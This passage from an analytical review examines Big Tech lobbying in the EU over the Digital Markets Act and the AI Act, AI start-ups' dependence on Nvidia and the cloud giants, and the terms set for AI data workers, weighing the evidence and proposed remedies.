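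The power is hard to use, however. According to the legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a breach is systematic only if the Commission has issued at least three non-compliance decisions against a gatekeeper within eight years and the gatekeeper has maintained, strengthened or extended its position. The Commission can then also temporarily ban the gatekeeper from making certain acquisitions. For a single breach, it can fine the gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and order it to stop. The maximum fine doubles to 20 per cent if the gatekeeper repeats a similar offence on the same service.

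The Commission did drop a broader proposal, the New Competition Tool, according to a submission to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The tool would have let the Commission impose remedies for structural competition problems without first finding an infringement. Bank and colleagues count the lack of a faster route to break-ups as Big Tech's first victory. But BusinessEurope, the main European employers' association, and large French companies also opposed the tool, which would have applied to every industry.

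This also explains part of the disagreement with Tarrant and Cowen. They compare the final DMA with the Commission's draft, so they do not count what the Commission had already left out of that draft.

### The fight over enforcement

Silva's review of the DMA's first year is more hopeful than the later Playbook. She found that the Commission had moved remarkably fast compared with its decade-long investigation of Google. Legal challenges do not suspend the rules, and in July 2024 TikTok's owner lost its case against being named a gatekeeper. But the unit that enforces the law had only about 80 officials, while the companies had hired large legal teams.

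Several companies complied in ways that preserved much of their control. Apple let developers avoid its 30 per cent commission but began charging 50 cents per installation for apps with more than a million downloads. Meta let users choose between accepting surveillance advertising and paying for a subscription. Silva did not take this as proof that the law had failed, because most observers had expected the companies to resist.

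In 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, according to Heinz and Batista Cabanas. The Brussels Times' *EU Digital Markets Act ramps up investigations into cloud and search practices* says one case was about "anti-steering", meaning limits on telling customers about offers elsewhere, and the other was about users' choices over their personal data. Silva had put Apple's maximum fine at about €35.7 billion, so the company was fined 1.4 per cent of that maximum. Each company had one decision against it, and a structural remedy requires three.

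The European Commission's *DMA Review* of April 2026 found real but limited progress. It reports that smaller browsers and search engines gained users, rival app stores opened on Apple's devices, and about 40 outside developers were using the gatekeepers' data-transfer tools. It also records complaints that gatekeepers were sidestepping their obligations. The Commission proposed no changes to the law. It had already begun to investigate whether the law should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which the first list of regulated services had left out.

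Both sides found the assessment too favourable. Brussels Signal's *Tech industry rejects EC's 'unbalanced' evaluation on Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the industry accused the Commission of ignoring harm to consumers and businesses. A CCIA manager said smaller companies lose between €8 billion and €114 billion a year, a range too wide to be very useful. Schwab, Parliament's lead member on the DMA, answered that there was little evidence of such side effects and that the gatekeepers themselves were promoting the idea. *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, blames the gatekeepers' continued dominance on lax enforcement and political interference by the Commission.

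Pressure also came from Washington. Meta called a DMA fine a "multibillion-dollar tariff", and US officials took up the complaint, SOMO reports. A Bot Populi summary of the Playbook adds that US representatives told the EU to change its technology rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. Norigami's article concludes that the pressure is working, but this seems premature for the DMA, since the article also acknowledges that EU institutions have kept defending their digital laws, and the April review left the text unchanged. The pressure could still make enforcement slower or milder, which would be harder to detect than an amendment.

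### The Playbook and platforms turned against a bill

In the Playbook's introduction, Silva and Norigami combine these tactics with cases from other countries and describe six strategies. Companies control the narrative, usually by equating regulation with lost innovation, and pay for an echo chamber of groups that repeat it. They use their own platforms as political weapons. They keep lobbying after a law has passed, through the courts and the bodies that implement it. They enlist the US government's trade power, and they reuse in one country what worked in another. Silva and Norigami acknowledge that most of this resembles the tobacco and oil industries' lobbying. The political use of platforms is different, because few other industries control the channels through which the public learns about a bill.

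Silva's article for SOMO describes Google's campaign against a Brazilian bill that would have made platforms responsible for harm from disinformation. In 2023, when Congress was about to vote on the bill, Google placed its own advertisement above search results for it, and YouTube put alerts in video creators' dashboards urging them to oppose it. On 1 May, the day before the planned vote, Google warned on its homepage that the bill would increase confusion about what is true. The government's consumer protection office threatened a fine of one million reais (about €159,000) an hour, and Google removed the homepage link while denying wrongdoing. Congress cancelled the vote for lack of support and later dropped the bill. Nieman Reports' *Journalists From Across the Globe Join Forces to Investigate Big Tech Lobby* also describes Google's use of YouTube and its homepage.

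It is hard to tell how much these messages mattered. Opponents had also spread a claim that the bill could lead to bans on parts of the Bible, which alarmed religious voters and politicians. In 2025 similar lobbying failed to stop a Brazilian law to protect children online, after a viral video turned public opinion against the platforms.

Australia offers clearer evidence of an effect. SOMO's *Australia*, also by Silva, recounts how Facebook blocked news there in February 2021, days before the final vote on a law that would make platforms pay publishers. The block also hit health departments and domestic violence services. Facebook called this accidental, but a whistleblower later disclosed that the company had wanted broad disruption. Within a week the government amended the bill so that platforms were no longer automatically required to negotiate, and Facebook restored the news.

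### Proposals for disclosure and limits

Bank and colleagues want think tanks to reveal their funders, and experts to disclose conflicts of interest whenever they take part in a policy debate. They also want consultancies that contact decision-makers for clients to join the Transparency Register and name who pays them. In a closing article for SOMO, Norigami goes further, arguing that society should reject Big Tech's funding of NGOs, think tanks and research bodies, and that the companies should disclose every group they fund worldwide.

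Disclosure is easier to defend than a general refusal of Big Tech's money. It would have exposed 3C's backing before the votes, and readers could still judge an analysis on its merits. A general refusal would also affect groups such as Bruegel, whose work the 2021 study treats as fairly moderate, and might leave them with fewer resources or dependent on other donors with their own interests.

The 2021 study also recommends that officials avoid events that are closed to the public, that do not name their sponsors, or that forbid participants to reveal who said what. Later that year, for example, the Atlantic Council, a US think tank that Apple funds, invited the EU's justice commissioner to an off-the-record dinner discussion with Apple in September, during the DMA negotiations. No notes of the discussion exist. The think tank told SOMO it wanted to bring together policymakers, industry leaders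 and experts. Officials may speak more freely in private, but they could still speak privately in meetings that they record and publish.

Norigami's article also proposes making it unlawful for companies to use their platforms to manipulate the public against a law, and cites Brazil's threatened fine as a model. That precedent is incomplete, since Google and Meta said they were exercising their freedom of expression and the Brazilian authorities shelved their investigations the following year. A general ban would have to distinguish manipulation from a company's right to argue against a bill. Forbidding a dominant search engine to put its own political messages on its homepage or above its results would be simpler, but would not have stopped Facebook from blocking the news in Australia.

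## Lobbying over the AI Act and the dependence of AI start-ups

Silva has written little about the AI Act. *The Lobby Network* touched on AI regulation in 2021, a few months after the Commission proposed the law, but she joined SOMO before the decisive negotiations and turned to the AI market instead. SOMO's main account of the lobbying is Norigami's EU article, which relies on an interview with Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory. That organisation had already published two reports on the subject in 2023, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, which Camille Schyns wrote and Vranken helped edit, and *Byte by byte*, which has no byline. Neither report credits Silva, and nothing connects her to the organisation's 2025 work on AI standards and advanced models.

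### The expert group and the standards bodies

Norigami's article starts with the expert group the Commission set up in 2018 to draft ethical guidelines for AI. It reports that 37 of the 56 members came from the technology industry and argues that their dominance led the Commission to regulate AI as a matter of product safety, with little attention to human rights.

The membership records contradict that figure. The European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) lists 52 experts. The Commission later replaced some who left. In *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, Breton (2022) told Parliament that the final group had 50 members, of whom 23 came from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counts 56 members,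 26 of them from business. Either way, business held 46 per cent of the seats, and some of those seats belonged to companies such as Airbus and BMW. EUobserver also found nine academics and civil society members whose institutions had funding ties to Big Tech, but adding them to the business members gives only 35 of the 56.

Industry could still be powerful without a majority. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher, led the work on "red lines", the uses of AI that the EU should forbid. He said industry representatives threatened to leave if the guidelines called any use "non-negotiable". The chair, a former Nokia executive, told him to remove that term. But the group rejected a suggestion from Google's representative to copy part of Google's own guidelines, and the Commission's 2021 proposal still banned some uses, including social scoring.

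The criticism of standard-setting is better supported. The Act describes the duties for high-risk systems in general terms, and two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical standards that supply the detail. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 per cent of the 143 members of the bodies' joint AI committee represented corporate interests, as Kroet (2025) reports in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Civil society had 9 per cent, according to *Setting the rules of their own game* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025), which adds that multinationals can sit on several national committees at once. A participant told the organisation in 2023 that consultants don't have to name their clients, so any count of affiliations is uncertain.

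Companies have much of the expertise needed to write workable standards, which partly explains why so many of them take part. Someone who complained to the European Ombudsman about the process wanted the Commission to apply its transparency and balance rules for expert groups. That would reveal who is drafting the standards, but business held almost half the seats in the 2018 group under such rules.

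### Lobbying after ChatGPT

In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed requirements for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission's draft had left out. Google and Microsoft replied that the duties should fall on companies that use a model for a high-risk purpose, because its developer can't know every purpose in advance. Schyns reports that the European Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, saw no benefit for its members in this approach, which would have left small firms responsible for models they had not built.

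The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the question urgent. The heads of OpenAI and Google, along with Microsoft's president, travelled to Europe to meet senior politicians. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions. On 13 October, Microsoft adapted its position to a new compromise, four days before the press reported the compromise.

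On 10 November the negotiations stalled because Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models (Verfassungsblog, *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, 2023). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) and SOMO's article both attribute the turnaround to Big Tech's lobbying.

National industrial policy explains at least as much. France had proposed rules for these models in 2022, before Mistral AI, the start-up it hoped would build a European ChatGPT, was founded in May 2023. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, then argued that the planned rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Germany had its own start-up, Aleph Alpha. These companies competed with Big Tech and had their own reasons to want lighter rules. They also had ties to Big Tech (Mistral's founders came from Google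 and Meta), but these do not show that they were lobbying on its behalf.

### Whether self-regulation prevailed

The three governments wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The Act instead imposes binding duties, although SOMO's article states that the governments' version prevailed when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack.

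Companies can sign the Act's code of practice to show that they meet these duties, and those that don't sign must prove compliance in another way. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission (2025) sought 60 independent experts to support enforcement of the rules.

Comparing the companies' demands with the final text gives a more mixed result.

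| Demand in 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|
| Google and Microsoft: no disclosure of copyrighted training material | Providers publish a summary of training content |
| Google: no separate tier for the most advanced models | The tier exists, with extra duties |
| Google and Microsoft: transparency rules only for deepfakes, or for images, audio and video | Chatbots must also make clear that they are AI |
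| Microsoft: no mention of independent experts | Providers run their own tests, though the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model |
| Microsoft: report energy efficiency, not environmental impact | Providers document energy consumption only |

The companies lost on the first three points and largely got what they wanted on the last two. Lobbying may well have narrowed the duties, but it didn't replace them with self-regulation.

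Lobbying then turned to the details of the code. In early 2025 Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The organisation argues that such lobbying weakened the code.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen several digital laws. By then Big Tech was meeting senior Commission staff more than once per working day on average, most often about AI, according to SOMO's article. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the package with the industry's demands in January 2026 and found many of the same ideas in both. In *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, ECNL, a non-profit specialising in civil society law, complained that the Commission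 had discussed the AI changes mainly with industry while the forum meant to advise it did not yet exist.

The AI part has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. People subject to AI in hiring or public services lose protection as a result. But the same amendment banned apps that generate fake nude images of people, so it was not purely deregulation. The matching demands are good evidence that the Commission shared the industry's view, but weaker evidence of why it did. The Commission had also tied the delay to late technical standards, without which companies would have had to guess how to comply.

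### The 12 start-ups

Governments had defended lighter rules in the name of start-ups that could challenge Big Tech. Silva's July 2025 study, *The real winners of the AI Race*, examines how independent these companies are. In February 2024, for example, less than three months after the deal on the AI Act, Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral, which committed in return to using Microsoft's cloud. Armangau reports in *Brussels AI ambitions risk fuelling Big Tech dominance, watchdog warns* that members of the European Parliament criticised the agreement.

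Silva selected the 12 most valuable start-ups developing generative AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, Aleph Alpha and Hugging Face. She then mapped their suppliers and routes to customers. This selection suits a study of supposed national champions, but it favours companies that train very large models and therefore need the most computing power. Big Tech's investments also helped make some of them valuable. We cannot infer from the results how dependent a typical small AI company is.

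| Layer | What start-ups need | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | 11 of 12 use Nvidia |
| Infrastructure | Large clusters of chips in data centres | 10 of 12 rely on Amazon, Microsoft or Google |
| Platforms | A marketplace where customers can use the models | 9 of 12 sell through Amazon, Microsoft or Google |

SOMO reports that Nvidia has between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for AI chips. Its advantage includes CUDA, the software that developers use to get the most out of its chips. Some of the start-ups also used chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or the specialist firm Cerebras, but these appeared only to supplement Nvidia's products.

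A start-up can buy chips and build its own cluster, use a public supercomputer, or rent capacity from a cloud provider, as most do. Amazon, Google and Microsoft spent about €672 billion on land, buildings and equipment between 2015 and 2024, far more than a new company could afford. Hugging Face trained one model, Bloom, on a French public supercomputer, but used Amazon's infrastructure for another.

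The same three companies run marketplaces where cloud customers can choose among AI models. The European Parliament picked Anthropic's Claude to search its historical archives, but its cloud contract limited the choice to models that Amazon offered. Of the 12 start-ups, only Aleph Alpha, Inflection and Adept were absent from these marketplaces. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff and acquired its intellectual property, and Amazon had done the same with Adept.

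OpenAI depended on Big Tech at every layer. It developed ChatGPT on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft received the exclusive right to sell access to the GPT models through its cloud. The original agreement barred OpenAI from using other cloud providers. A later version, still in force when Silva published her study, allowed this only if Microsoft declined to supply the capacity.

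### From dependence to control

Silva concludes that Big Tech companies exercise significant control over the market, including products that others develop. The counts alone don't establish this, because they record only whether a start-up uses a supplier, not how much it buys, on what terms, or how quickly it could leave. A start-up that divides its work among three cloud providers counts the same as one tied to a single provider.

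These relationships can change. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal, while OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A customer that large has considerable bargaining power, but the commitment also ties OpenAI to Microsoft for years. In March 2025, the UK's competition authority had found that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not grown into control.

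xAI, which Elon Musk owned, used cloud services at first and then succeeded in building its own data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) identifies Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to xAI's parent company SpaceX, as the world's largest data centre. Silva had already argued that only small projects or start-ups owned by the world's richest man could build their own capacity. The size of Colossus 2 supports her point that doing so at a large scale takes great wealth, though it also shows that the three cloud companies can face a new competitor.

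The marketplaces also need popular models. Microsoft quickly offered those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, although they competed with OpenAI's. This gives the makers of the best models some leverage, much more than less successful developers have. S&P Global (2026) found that three of the ten best-funded generative AI start-ups at the beginning of 2024 had since gone bankrupt, been hollowed out or lost their teams to larger companies. Most of the others had raised no new money or had changed strategy because they could not keep up with the leading model developers. These include OpenAI and Anthropic, so new companies face obstacles besides Big Tech.

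Silva's case is strongest where a supplier also competes with its customer. Alphabet and Microsoft operate at every stage of the value chain, according to *The generative AI sector*, a 2024 analysis. They can therefore profit from a start-up's computing bill and its sales while offering a rival product. The French competition authority described free cloud credits that attract customers and high costs that deter them from leaving, and its UK counterpart expected the same practices to affect AI. This is evidence of market power, but it does not show that suppliers control what a start-up develops.

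### The terms set for data workers

It is easier to measure how much the companies that label and check AI training data depend on Big Tech. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* used public sources to identify at least 30 such suppliers to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, described the research as newly released in April 2026. Amazon had 18 suppliers, and Google and Microsoft had 15 each. A single client could account for 14 to 48 per cent of a supplier's revenue, while the clients could spread their work among many suppliers.

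Google's contract with Appen shows how much one client's decision can affect a company. US workers on the project won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaints and a union campaign. A year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, which had brought in about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency, and the timing does not prove that the pay rise caused the decision. Appen cut its costs by $13.5 million and dismissed at least 100 direct employees.

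Ownership can have similar effects. After Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, Google cut ties with the supplier, reportedly to keep its plans from Meta. Scale AI then announced that it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. It told SOMO that there was no evidence linking the investment to workers' earnings or opportunities.

The evidence on pay and conditions is thinner. Fairwork, a research project based partly at the University of Oxford, had assessed only four of the 30 suppliers, and all scored below five out of ten. Two guaranteed the minimum wage and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen says it has since introduced minimum rates, and Scale AI calls the assessment subjective. Dias's reporting also indicates low pay, with Brazilians who checked content for Meta through Appen earning about $0.10 per post and sometimes nothing.

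Silva wants Big Tech to disclose its suppliers and take responsibility for their workers, and she wants governments to apply labour law however companies organise the work. Governments may hesitate because they want the jobs. Kenya's president has promised a million jobs through outsourcing and other digital services, according to Fairwork (2025). International minimum standards, which Silva also supports, would make it harder for companies to play one country off against another.

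### Merger control, competition rules and break-ups

Silva argues for merger control and break-ups partly because market power and lobbying reinforce each other. In AI, public support for national champions can add to this cycle, because start-ups spend much of their money on Big Tech's chips and computing. Silva therefore warns that state aid may strengthen the companies it is meant to challenge.

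Silva wants competition authorities to examine investments and partnerships as parts of a wider strategy rather than one at a time. This would address a gap, since a company can gain influence through a minority stake, or hire a start-up's staff without buying it. She called for regulators to block Meta's deal with Scale AI, and now wants merger reviews to consider the effects on workers. The objection is that start-ups need the money. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and a rule that discouraged such deals could leave new developers with fewer ways to pay for computing. Authorities could allow the investment but forbid exclusive terms.

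Silva also proposes making it easier to switch between cloud providers. This remedy fits her evidence best, because it targets the lock-in that the French and UK authorities described. It would help less with chips, where Nvidia's software ties customers to its products.

For cloud services, the study goes further and calls for either utility-style regulation or structural separation. Separating a cloud business from the rest of the company would remove its incentive to favour the company's AI models. It would not reduce that business's share of the cloud market, make data centres cheaper or weaken Nvidia's position. Separation could also take years, and the market may change considerably in that time. Utility-style rules on fair access would be less drastic, but regulators would have to detect discrimination in complex contracts and prices.

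The political case for a break-up is even weaker, because competitors may oppose the same rules. Mistral and Aleph Alpha competed with Big Tech, but in the AI Act negotiations the governments that backed them resisted the same rules that Google and Microsoft wanted to weaken. Separate companies might still lobby against one another after a break-up, as hotels and smaller retailers did when they supported the DMA.
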